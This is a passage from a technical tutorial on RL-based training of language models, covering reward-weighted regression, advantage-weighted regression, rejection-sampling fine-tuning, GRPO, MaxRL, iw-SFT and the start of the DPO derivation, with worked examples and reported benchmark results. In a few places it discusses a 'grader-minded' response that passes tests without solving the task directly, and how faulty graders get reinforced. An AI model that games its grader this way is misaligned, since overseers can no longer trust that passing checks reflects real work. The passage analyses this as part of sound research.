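where the averages and the variance are over the old policy's responses. A variance is never negative, so the expected reward never falls. In the example the variance is 0.25 and the gain is 0.25/0.50 = 0.50, which takes the pass rate from 0.50 to 1.

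For tasks with many steps, Štrupl and colleagues apply the same calculation to $Q$ in a single state. Using the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards gives an expected return of $\mathbb{E}[Q^2]/V$, which is at least $V$. A standard argument then extends the improvement to using the new policy at every step. The gain is positive wherever $Q$ varies among the actions the policy takes. If those actions are all equally good in every state, the policy does not change.

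Steady improvement could still stall short of the best policy. Štrupl and colleagues gave the first proof that RWR reaches it, under these conditions:

- Every reward is strictly positive.
- There is no function approximation. The policy can be any distribution, and each round uses the exact $Q$ and $V$.
- The initial policy gives every action some probability.
- Situations and actions form closed, bounded sets on which rewards and transitions vary continuously. (Any finite set qualifies.)

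The values then converge to the optimal ones, and the policy concentrates on the best actions. The main step in the proof is that each round multiplies the probability ratio of a worse action to a better one by the ratio of their $Q$ values. Once the values have settled, this factor stays below one, so the worse action's probability shrinks geometrically.

Small differences in reward therefore compound. If the grader gave C a reward of 1 and B only 0.8, each round would multiply C's odds against B by 1.25, and C would overtake B in the tenth round despite starting out nine times rarer. For finite problems, Štrupl and colleagues bound the remaining error by a constant times $\alpha^n$ after $n$ rounds, where

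$$\alpha = \frac{2\lambda}{0.9 + 1.1\lambda}$$

and $\lambda$ is the highest value of any suboptimal action as a fraction of the optimum. A $\lambda$ of 0.8 gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.90.

The theorem guarantees maximum reward, but when several actions tie for best, it doesn't determine how the policy divides its probability among them. In the one-prompt case, the closed form shows that B and C keep their initial ratio.

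Language models don't meet the conditions. They are function approximators, for which Štrupl and colleagues expect convergence to a local optimum at best. The main theorem also excludes rewards of 0. On a prompt that the policy never solves, $V$ is 0 and the update is undefined, while on other prompts some probabilities drop to exactly zero, which complicates the proof. Adding a constant to all rewards makes them positive, but it slows learning. With rewards of 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, the full fit in the example gives 0.33, 0.60 and 0.07, a pass rate of 0.67 instead of 1. By contrast, adding a constant doesn't change the expected policy gradient.

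### Transformed rewards

Adding a constant to the reward changes only how fast the policy learns, but other transformations can change which policy it ends up with. Peters and Schaal worked with unbounded rewards, which no constant can make positive everywhere, so they passed them through a nonlinear function. They assumed that a strictly monotonic function meeting a few further conditions would not change the best policy.

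Štrupl and colleagues refute this with an example of two actions. The first always earns 1. The second earns 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 2/3, so the first action is better. If we replace each reward $r$ with $3^r$, the first action always earns 3, while the second earns 9 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 11/3. The second action now has the higher average, so a policy trained on the transformed rewards would converge to it. The exponential function favors gambles because it stretches high rewards more than low ones.

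The reversal requires randomness in the rewards, because if a grader always gives the same response the same score, an increasing function can't change which response to a prompt is best. It also can't happen with rewards of 0 and 1, even if the grader is unreliable, because any increasing function of two values is equivalent to a linear one. It is more likely when scores are finely graded and vary from one grading to the next.

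### Advantage weights from a limit on movement

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, arrive at exponential weights by another route. Their method, AWR, starts from samples drawn from some policy $\mu$ and looks for a policy that improves on $\mu$ as much as possible without straying far from it. They measure the distance by the *KL divergence*,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},$$

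which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as $\pi$ favors responses that $\mu$ rarely gives. For one prompt, with the advantage $A(y) = r(y) - V$, the problem is to maximize $\sum_y \pi(y) A(y)$ while keeping the divergence below a limit. The usual technique replaces the limit with a penalty at some price $\beta$:

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_y \pi(y) A(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}, \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_y \pi(y) = 1.$$

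At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ must equal the same constant $c$, which enforces the condition that probabilities sum to one:

$$A(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} - \beta = c.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \mu(y)\, e^{A(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Direct preference optimization starts from an optimum of the same exponential form.

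A network usually can't represent $\pi^*$ exactly, so the second half of the derivation looks for the network policy closest to it, the one that minimizes $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. Only one part of this divergence depends on $\theta$, and minimizing it amounts to maximizing

$$\sum_y \pi^*(y) \log \pi_\theta(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\,[\,e^{A(y)/\beta} \log \pi_\theta(y)\,].$$

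The result is a supervised fit to samples from $\mu$, each weighted by $e^{A/\beta}$. These weights are always positive, so the fit trains the policy to imitate even failed responses, only less strongly than successful ones.

In robotics, the derivation needs an approximation because changing the policy changes which situations the robot encounters. Peng and colleagues evaluate the new policy in the situations that $\mu$ visits, which is accurate only while the two policies are close. The approximation is unnecessary when a language model answers a prompt with one complete response, because the model doesn't influence which prompts it receives.

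The parameter $\beta$ is called the *temperature*. In the three-response example, the advantages are −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B and C. At temperature 1, the weights are 0.607 for A and 1.649 for B and C, and the full fit gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.269, 0.658 and 0.073.

| Temperature | A | B | C | KL divergence from the old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.438 | 0.506 | 0.056 | 0.008 |
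| 1 | 0.269 | 0.658 | 0.073 | 0.111 |
| 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.884 | 0.098 | 0.603 |
| Near 0 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.693 |

A high temperature barely changes the policy, and a temperature near zero reproduces the RWR fit with rewards of 0 and 1. In every row, B is nine times as likely as C, because equal rewards on the same prompt give equal advantages and therefore equal weights.

### What the baseline does

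Peng and colleagues write RWR with weights $e^{r/\beta}$, so that the baseline $V$ is the only difference between its weights and those of AWR. On a single prompt this difference has no effect on the full fit. Since

$$e^{(r - V)/\beta} = e^{r/\beta} \times e^{-V/\beta},$$

the baseline multiplies every weight for that prompt by the same number, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one.

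It doesn't cancel across prompts. One network answers all the prompts, and when the network can't fit them all perfectly, it better fits those with more total weight. For example, an easy prompt might have a pass rate of 0.9 and a hard one a pass rate of 0.1, at temperature 1.

| Weight on each sample | Average weight, easy prompt | Average weight, hard prompt | Easy relative to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
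| $r$ | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.0 |
| $e^{r}$ | 2.55 | 1.17 | 2.2 |
| $e^{r - V}$ | 1.04 | 1.06 | 0.98 |

If the plain reward is the weight, the easy prompt counts nine times as much as the hard one, although the policy has far more left to learn on the hard one. More generally, Štrupl and colleagues point out that RWR with function approximation weights errors more heavily in situations with a higher value.

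The last row also corrects for a simplification in the AWR derivation. Finding the closest network policy requires weighting every prompt equally, which means dividing by each prompt's own $Z$, but Peng and colleagues leave that factor out of their final objective. Because advantages average zero, $Z$ stays close to 1 at high temperatures and the omission has little effect. At low temperatures, $Z$ can differ enormously between prompts.

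### AWR in practice

Peng and colleagues keep the most recent 50,000 samples in a *replay buffer*. Each round, they add about 2,000 from the latest policy and train on the whole buffer. The sampling policy $\mu$ is then a mixture of past policies, and the penalty keeps the new policy near that mixture. In their tests, small buffers made training unstable, while large ones made it steadier but sometimes slower, since old samples keep the new policy closer to earlier ones.

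The derivation calls for an average outcome for each action, but the buffer usually holds only one. Putting a single noisy outcome into an exponential gives a biased weight, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. Štrupl and colleagues' gamble also looks better than the safe action when the weights come from single outcomes.

Exponential weights can become very large, so Peng and colleagues cap them at 20 and set the temperature at 0.05. Every sample with an advantage above 0.15 then gets the maximum weight, while an advantage of −0.15 gives a weight of 0.05, which is 400 times smaller. Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues (2021) report in *Q-Value Weighted Regression* that advantage-weighted regression first divides advantages by their standard deviation across the batch, so these thresholds are only 0.15 standard deviations from the mean. The exponential weighting therefore works almost like a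 rule that keeps above-average samples and drops the rest.

The tests of AWR used simulated bodies and a simulated lunar lander. These are the average final scores over five training runs:

| Task | RWR | PPO | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 181 | 1,161 | 5,067 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,400 | 4,920 | 9,136 |
| Hopper | 605 | 1,391 | 3,405 |
| Humanoid | 509 | 695 | 4,996 |
| LunarLander | 185 | 121 | 229 |
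| Walker2d | 406 | 2,617 | 5,813 |

AWR beat RWR on every task, by more than a factor of ten on Ant and Walker2d. On Humanoid, AWR scored well below soft actor-critic, a more complex off-policy method, which reached 8,048. When the task was to imitate recorded movements, AWR and RWR tied at 0.86 on a dog's trot, but RWR scored 0.03 on a humanoid cartwheel, against 0.78 for AWR.

These scores compare methods that differ in several ways at once. To separate the causes, Peng and colleagues removed one component of AWR at a time. Removing the replay buffer or the baseline hurt performance most, while a simpler estimate of the returns remained competitive on some tasks. They present these results as learning curves, without a score for each component, so it is unclear how much of the gap in the table the baseline explains. The baseline does appear to matter in practice, even though it cancels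 on any single prompt.

Kozakowski and colleagues found that the weights stop mattering when the data contain exactly one action for each situation. The log-likelihood of that action is at most zero and its weight is positive, so the fit is best when the action has probability one, *whatever the weight*. A large enough network, trained for long enough, will therefore copy the data, including the failures. They tested this in a game with a row of $N$ bits, where each move flips one bit and the goal is to turn zeros into ones. AWR's performance started to deteriorate at $N = 8$, and at 20 to 30 it struggled to flip even one zero. A variant that scores several possible actions in each situation still performed well at 30.

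For a language model, the equivalent is training on one response per prompt. If AWR fit that data fully, the model would memorize wrong answers as firmly as right ones. The weights can favor one response over another only if the data contain several responses to the same prompt, if training stops early, or if the model generalizes between prompts.

### One gradient step and a finished fit

RWR with plain rewards maximizes the surrogate from the previous section, so its first gradient step is exactly a policy-gradient step. AWR's first step is a policy-gradient step on the transformed reward $e^{A/\beta}$. With rewards of 0 and 1 and temperature 1, this step has the same direction as the ordinary policy gradient on the example prompt and is 1.04 times as long. When gradients are combined across prompts, the two directions differ, because AWR multiplies the gradient of the prompt with a pass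 rate of 0.1 by a factor 2.2 times as large as for the prompt with a pass rate of 0.9.

Running the fit to completion moves the policy further than the policy-gradient step does, and differently. It adds the logarithm of each response's weight to that response's adjustable score from the previous section, plus a constant shared by all responses. B and C have the same weight, so their scores rise by the same amount, whereas the policy-gradient step raised B's score nine times as much as C's.

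Most real training falls between these extremes. Suppose we fit the three-response policy to the exact RWR objective with gradient steps of size 1, without drawing new samples. Over the first eleven steps, the ratio of B to C rises from 9 to about 18 because B's larger share of the data dominates the early gradients, and C's probability dips slightly below its initial 0.05. After that, B has nearly reached its target while C has most of its increase left, so the ratio slowly falls back toward 9. Stopping the fit early can therefore favor the more common response even though completing it would not.

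## Filtering and rejection sampling, and the objective they optimize

With rewards of 0 and 1, reward-weighted regression is a filter that keeps the successes and imitates them. The best possible fit from the previous section becomes

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid y \text{ is correct}),$$

which is the old policy with its failures removed.

Filtering avoids the negative weights that made long fits unsafe. But *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that fitting the filtered samples keeps the policy near the distribution that produced them, which limits how far the policy can improve before it needs new samples.

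### One dataset, one round or many

*Filtered behavior cloning* applies the filter to a fixed dataset, which may come from people, other models or old training runs. It is a standard baseline in robotics. Qin and Springenberg list results for a simulated hopping robot. With recordings of mixed quality, imitating every recording scored 18.1, imitating only the best 10 percent scored 75.9, and the best of four reinforcement learning methods for fixed data scored 95.0. With recordings from an expert, the filtered imitator scored 110.9 and beat all four methods. A strict filter can leave too little data. On a simulated kitchen task, keeping only the top 5 percent lowered the score from 62.5 to 28.9.

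*Rejection-sampling fine-tuning* draws the responses from the model itself. In its basic form, which Yuan and colleagues applied to school mathematics in 2023, developers sample many responses per prompt, keep the correct ones and fine-tune on them in a single round. Other methods repeat the process, and they differ in how they find successful responses and in which model they fine-tune in each round.

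| Method | Date | Source of the responses | After the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered behavior cloning | In use by 2021 | A fixed dataset | Training ends |
| Expert iteration | 2017 | The policy, aided by a search procedure | The improved policy guides the next search |
| STaR | March 2022 | One response per problem, plus a second attempt with a hint | Generate again, then refit the original model |
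| RAFT | April 2023 | Several samples per prompt, keeping the best | Generate again, then continue from the current model |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | August 2023 | Many samples per prompt | Training ends |
| ReST-EM | December 2023 | Many samples per prompt | Generate again, then refit the original model |

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the expert iteration loop without the search. Their model wrote out its reasoning for each problem, and they trained it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer. They noted that this approximates a policy gradient, because a reward of 0 cancels the gradient of every failed attempt. It is only an approximation because they took the model's most probable response instead of a random sample, and made many updates on each batch.

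A filter provides no training signal on problems that the model never solves. Zelikman and colleagues therefore showed the model the correct answer to each problem it had failed, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on the result with the hint deleted. Those responses are off-policy, since the model produced them for a different prompt. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 72.5 percent on a test of commonsense questions, about the same as a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) reports that such hints led to many more solutions with a correct answer and faulty reasoning, which a filter that checks only the answer keeps.

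Singh and colleagues' method, ReST-EM, uses random sampling and no hints. On competition mathematics and programming problems, Google's PaLM 2 models improved more when trained on their own filtered solutions than on solutions written by people. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds, possibly because the models overfit to a small set of problems.

*RAFT* (2023) keeps the highest-scoring of $K$ responses, so it also works with graded rewards. The paper describes this as repeatedly imitating a best-of-$K$ policy. With rewards of 0 and 1, the highest-scoring responses are the correct ones, if any are correct.

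### Weights determine the objective

On-policy training with 0/1 rewards always pushes the pass rate up, but different weights emphasize different prompts. Davis and Recht derived the exact objective that each choice of weights maximizes.

Take one prompt with pass rate $p$ and draw $M$ samples. Suppose that a sample's weight depends only on whether it is correct and on how many of the other samples are. When $s$ of the others are correct, a correct sample gets weight $b_s$ and an incorrect one gets $a_s$. For a fixed $s$, the expected contribution of one sample is

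$$b_s \nabla_\theta\, p + a_s \nabla_\theta (1 - p) = (b_s - a_s)\, \nabla_\theta\, p.$$

The number $s$ follows a binomial distribution, so averaging over it gives an expected update of $h'(p)\,\nabla_\theta\, p$, where

$$h'(p) = \sum_{s=0}^{M-1} (b_s - a_s) \binom{M-1}{s} p^s (1-p)^{M-1-s}.$$

By the chain rule, this is the gradient of $h(p)$, so training performs gradient ascent on the average of $h(p)$ over prompts. $h$ increases with the pass rate $p$ whenever correct samples get larger weights than incorrect ones.

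Only the difference $b_s - a_s$ appears in the formula, so a method that trains only on successes can match the expected gradient of one that also uses failures.

REINFORCE assigns 1 to a correct sample and 0 to an incorrect one. The binomial probabilities sum to one, so $h'(p) = 1$ and $h(p) = p$.

*Rejection sampling.* Each prompt's update is the average log-likelihood gradient of its correct samples, and prompts with no correct sample are skipped. Then $b_s = M/(s+1)$, $a_s = 0$ and

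$$h'(p) = \frac{1 - (1-p)^M}{p}.$$

For large $M$ this approaches $1/p$, the derivative of $\log p$. A slight change to the procedure gives the logarithm exactly. Instead of drawing a fixed number of samples, keep drawing until a fixed number of correct ones have come up. If $C$ is the set of correct responses, then

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{\sum_{y \in C} \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y)}{\sum_{y \in C} \pi_\theta(y)} = \frac{\sum_{y \in C} \pi_\theta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)}{\sum_{y \in C} \pi_\theta(y)} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \mid y \in C\,].$$

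The last expression is the average supervised gradient over correct responses, which is what the procedure estimates.

*GRPO.* A reward of 0 or 1 has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With large groups, GRPO subtracts $p$ from the reward, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and divides by this standard deviation. The expected update is

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\, \big(2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}\big).$$

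With smaller groups, or with the small constant that implementations add to the denominator, the match is only approximate.

### An easy prompt and a hard one

Suppose the policy solves one prompt 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent. The table gives the factor $h'(p)$ by which each method multiplies the pass-rate gradient.

| Method | What it maximizes | Factor at 0.9 | Factor at 0.1 | Both factors with 8 samples per prompt |
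|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Rejection sampling | Nearly $\log p$ | 1.11 | 10 | 1.11 and 5.70 |
| GRPO | Nearly $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 3.33 | 3.33 | 2.33 and 2.33 |

Rejection sampling puts nine times as much weight on the hard prompt as on the easy one, or about five times as much with only eight samples. GRPO and REINFORCE each weight the two prompts equally, and GRPO's larger factor acts like a higher learning rate. But GRPO's factor falls to 2 at a pass rate of 0.5, so compared with REINFORCE it favors very easy and very hard prompts over those of medium difficulty.

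The pass-rate gradient also varies with difficulty. If a policy has one adjustable score per prompt that controls how often it is correct, the gradient is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 for both of these prompts. A step of size 1 then raises both scores by 0.09 under REINFORCE and by 0.30 under GRPO. Under the logarithm, it raises them by 0.10 and 0.90, respectively.

On a single prompt, the factor changes only the length of the expected step. These methods therefore shift the balance between the direct solution B and the grader-minded solution C from the earlier example along the same path, and differ only in how fast they do so.

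Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any $h$ over the identity. They compare the debate over GRPO and REINFORCE to the one over loss functions in classification, where the best choice varies by task. If the policy is flexible enough to solve every prompt, all the objectives have the same optimum, with every pass rate at 1. But real training stops long before every pass rate is 1, so the factors still affect which prompts a model learns first.

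*Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) builds on the arcsine result to show that every rule for sampling prompts also implies its own objective. For example, showing the hard prompt ten times as often has the same expected effect as multiplying its factor by ten.

Giving hard prompts extra weight can reinforce wrong responses if the grader makes mistakes. Suppose the grader accepts 1 percent of incorrect responses. On a prompt that the policy answers correctly 90 percent of the time, about one accepted response in a thousand is wrong. On a prompt that it answers correctly 1 percent of the time, about half of the accepted responses are wrong, and the logarithm multiplies that prompt's weight by about 50.

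### Averaging per prompt or pooling

The logarithm result requires averaging over each prompt's successes separately. Many implementations instead pool all the kept samples into one dataset and weight them equally. Each prompt then counts in proportion to its number of successes, as it did with plain reward weights in the previous section, which cancels the factor of $1/p$. Pooled filtering therefore follows the REINFORCE objective, up to a constant factor shared by the whole batch.

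Singh and colleagues derive ReST-EM from the log-probability of success, but the loss in their algorithm weights each sample by its reward without dividing by the prompt's pass rate, so it is a bound on the pass rate itself, like the one in the previous section. Xiong and colleagues also write the RAFT loss as a sum over a pooled dataset.

Pooling can leave very little data from hard prompts. In an experiment in *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), hard prompts made up 34 of the 100 training prompts but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept samples. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes the same bias. Its method averages within each prompt and uses the prompt's acceptance rate and gradient size to decide how many samples to draw. On mathematics problems, this made RAFT converge two to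 four times faster.

### Maximum likelihood as a sum of pass@k terms

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong tasks should maximize the log-probability of the right answer, as supervised classifiers do. It contends that developers maximize the plain pass rate only because they can't differentiate through the sampling.

The argument rests on *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct, which equals $1 - (1-p)^k$. The standard series for the logarithm is

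$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \nabla_\theta \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}k.$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The later terms matter most on hard prompts, where success usually takes many attempts. At a pass rate of 0.1, the first term contributes 1 to the factor, the first two together contribute 1.9, and the first eight contribute 5.70.

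That last number also appears in the table above because the paper's method, MaxRL, starts from the same rule of averaging over successes. REINFORCE divides the summed gradients of the correct samples by the total number of samples, $N$. MaxRL divides by the number of correct samples instead, and the expected result is exactly the first $N$ terms of the series. Drawing more samples therefore brings MaxRL's objective closer to the logarithm, whereas in REINFORCE it only reduces noise. In practice, MaxRL also subtracts a baseline and skips prompts with no correct samples, which shortens the series by one term.

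The exact log-likelihood can be computed in image classification, so MaxRL could be compared directly with ordinary supervised training. With enough samples, MaxRL closely tracked supervised training, while REINFORCE barely improved from its low initial pass rate. On a million computer-generated mazes, MaxRL with 4 samples per maze beat REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline and 128 samples, and MaxRL with 16 samples beat GRPO with 128.

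The paper also reports results for two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks. It raised pass@k above both the untrained model and the GRPO model in seven of eight comparisons, while GRPO often lowered it for large $k$. GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to reach the same success rate with repeated attempts, assuming a perfect verifier to pick out the correct one. On a small fixed dataset, MaxRL learned more slowly at first and overtook the other methods only after about 30 passes through the data. The method applies only to rewards of 0 and 1 and, so far, only to on-policy training.

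These results support giving hard prompts more weight than GRPO does, but they don't show that the logarithm is the best choice. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies a family of factors $p^{-\gamma}$, with REINFORCE at $\gamma = 0$ and the logarithm at $\gamma = 1$. Larger values of $\gamma$ amplify rare successes, which are also the noisiest part of the data. Zheng finds that the best value depends on the evaluation metric, how easily each prompt's pass rate changes, and the noise.

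### How much filtering alone achieves

Xiong and colleagues compared filtering with full reinforcement learning on about 860,000 mathematics problems. Each iteration used 1,024 prompts, with four responses per prompt. The scores below are average accuracies over three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Method | Responses it trains on | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
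| No further training | None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | Preferred and rejected pairs | 48.8 | – |
| RAFT | Correct ones | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | All | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE with rewards of ±1 | All | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | Correct ones | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | All | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT to correct for making several updates on one batch. Adding both raised the Qwen model's score by 3.8 points, but adding the ratio without clipping did worse than plain RAFT. RAFT++, which trains only on successes, came within 0.2 points of GRPO on one model and 0.8 on the other.

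RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, then slowed after about 100 iterations and fell behind. Its *entropy*, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability, dropped much more quickly than GRPO's over the same period. Xiong and colleagues conclude that negative samples help preserve exploration. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 kept the entropy steadier and improved the later results.

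The expected gradient depends only on the difference between the weights for correct and incorrect samples, so it can't fully explain this drop. Random drift is probably part of the cause. When all four responses to a prompt are correct, GRPO makes no update, but RAFT++ still reinforces whichever four were sampled. Rare correct responses can then disappear by chance, as they can in reward-weighted regression with small batches.

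Xiong and colleagues also removed parts of the training signal one at a time, using the LLaMA model. The largest gain over REINFORCE with ±1 rewards came from discarding prompts whose samples were all wrong. Discarding prompts whose samples were all correct and dividing by the standard deviation each helped little. They conclude that GRPO does well mainly because it ignores the all-wrong prompts, where REINFORCE gives every response a weight of −1.

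Under Davis and Recht's formula with four samples per prompt, discarding groups in which every sample is wrong changes the factor from 2 to $2 - (1-p)^3$, where $p$ is the pass rate. This is 2.00 at a pass rate of 0.9 and 1.27 at 0.1, so the filter moves weight away from hard prompts, the opposite of what MaxRL does. The filter's benefit probably comes from removing noisy updates, as Xiong and colleagues suggest, rather than from a better objective.

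Rejection-sampling fine-tuning did much worse than GRPO in Chaudhry's experiment, which trained Qwen3-4B-Base on puzzles about filtering and transforming lists of integers. After one round, accuracy was 66.9 percent, about the same as the untrained model's 67.3. GRPO reached 77.8 percent on the same 73 prompts. GRPO drew more samples in that comparison, but it also led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two prompt sets where both methods drew the same number. Most of GRPO's gain over the untrained model was on hard problems.

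Stale samples explain part of the difference between the two studies. RAFT draws new responses at every iteration, whereas Chaudhry's filter sampled once from the untrained model and trained on those samples for several passes. Repeating the filter for three rounds raised accuracy to 70.1 percent, which closed about 30 percent of the gap. GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times, trained on failures as well as successes, and used a higher learning rate. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences, and it tested only one model on one kind of puzzle.

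GRPO mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. With 64 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 98.0 percent of a subset of the test problems, and the GRPO models solved between 95.7 and 96.7 percent.

### Reweighting instead of resampling

Fresh samples are expensive, and a fixed dataset can't supply them. Qin and Springenberg's importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning (iw-SFT) imitates their effect with the bound-tightening weights from the previous section, $q(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$, where $q$ stays close to the current policy. This works because

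$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\!\left[\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\, r(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\,[\,r(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)\,],$$

so the old examples stand in for samples from $q$. If $q$ always equals the current policy, the gradient is the ratio-corrected policy gradient.

Qin and Springenberg illustrate the benefit of importance weighting with a choice between two levers. The right lever always pays 1, and the left one pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. If the data come from random choices, two thirds of the successes are pulls of the right lever. A policy fitted to those successes chooses the right lever two thirds of the time and earns 5/6 on average. A second round with fresh samples would raise that share to 4/5, and a third to 8/9. With importance weighting, the policy learns to always pull the right lever, which is optimal, without any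 new data. Qin and Springenberg warn that the same mechanism collapses the policy onto a single action, which in this example is the best one.

For language models, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 carefully selected reasoning examples written by a Gemini model.

| Benchmark | Plain supervised fine-tuning | iw-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 56.7 | 66.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 60.6 | 64.1 |
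| MATH500 (mathematics) | 94.4 | 94.8 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gain there is three more problems solved. On GPQA, plain fine-tuning also reached 63.6 when the model had to reason longer before answering. The weights also differed slightly from those in the derivation, because Qin and Springenberg didn't have the probabilities that Gemini gave to its own responses and used those of the Qwen model before training instead. Their weights therefore favor examples that training has already made more likely. In a later comparison, *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that iw-SFT behaved much like its own method during training but performed worse in the end.

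## Direct preference optimization and the KL-regularized optimum

The weights so far have come from scores. But no program can score qualities like tact or helpfulness, so developers often have a person read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The standard method is to fit a reward model to these comparisons, then train the policy against it, usually with PPO and a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

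*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both stages with one classification loss on the preference pairs. The method, DPO, has no separate reward model and draws no samples during training. Its derivation starts from the policy that the two-stage procedure is meant to produce.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

For one prompt, the recipe's second stage looks for the policy that solves

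$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the reference policy. The AWR derivation solved the same problem by setting derivatives equal. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the objective instead, which also shows how much every other policy loses. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

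Substituting $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} = Z\, \pi^*(y)$ into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \,\right] = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum, and any other policy's objective value is lower by $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the formula assumes $\pi$ can be any possible policy.

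In the programming example, if the reference is the starting policy and $\beta = 1$, then $Z = 0.5 + 0.5e = 1.859$, and the optimal policy assigns probabilities of 0.269, 0.658 and 0.073 to A, B and C. One exact AWR fit at temperature 1 gave the same distribution, because the baseline cancels on a single prompt.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
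| Reference | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Optimum $\pi^*$ | 0.269 | 0.658 | 0.073 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| Failures removed | 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 |
| Only B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.799 | 0.201 |
| Only C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.996 | −1.996 |

At this price, a policy that always passes the tests scores worse than the untrained one.

### From preferences to a classification loss

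Taking logarithms in the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

For a real language model, $Z$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. Comparisons make it unnecessary. Under the *Bradley-Terry model*, a standard statistical model of preferences, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference in reward:

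$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big).$$

Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z$ cancels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right).$$

The log-ratios in the example are −0.620 for A and 0.380 for both B and C. A's log-ratio is exactly 1 lower than the others, as is its reward, so people would prefer B to A with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$ and would be evenly split between B and C.

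The reward has now disappeared from the equation. Rafailov and colleagues put the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$ and look for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most likely. If $y_w$ is the preferred response in a pair and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss is

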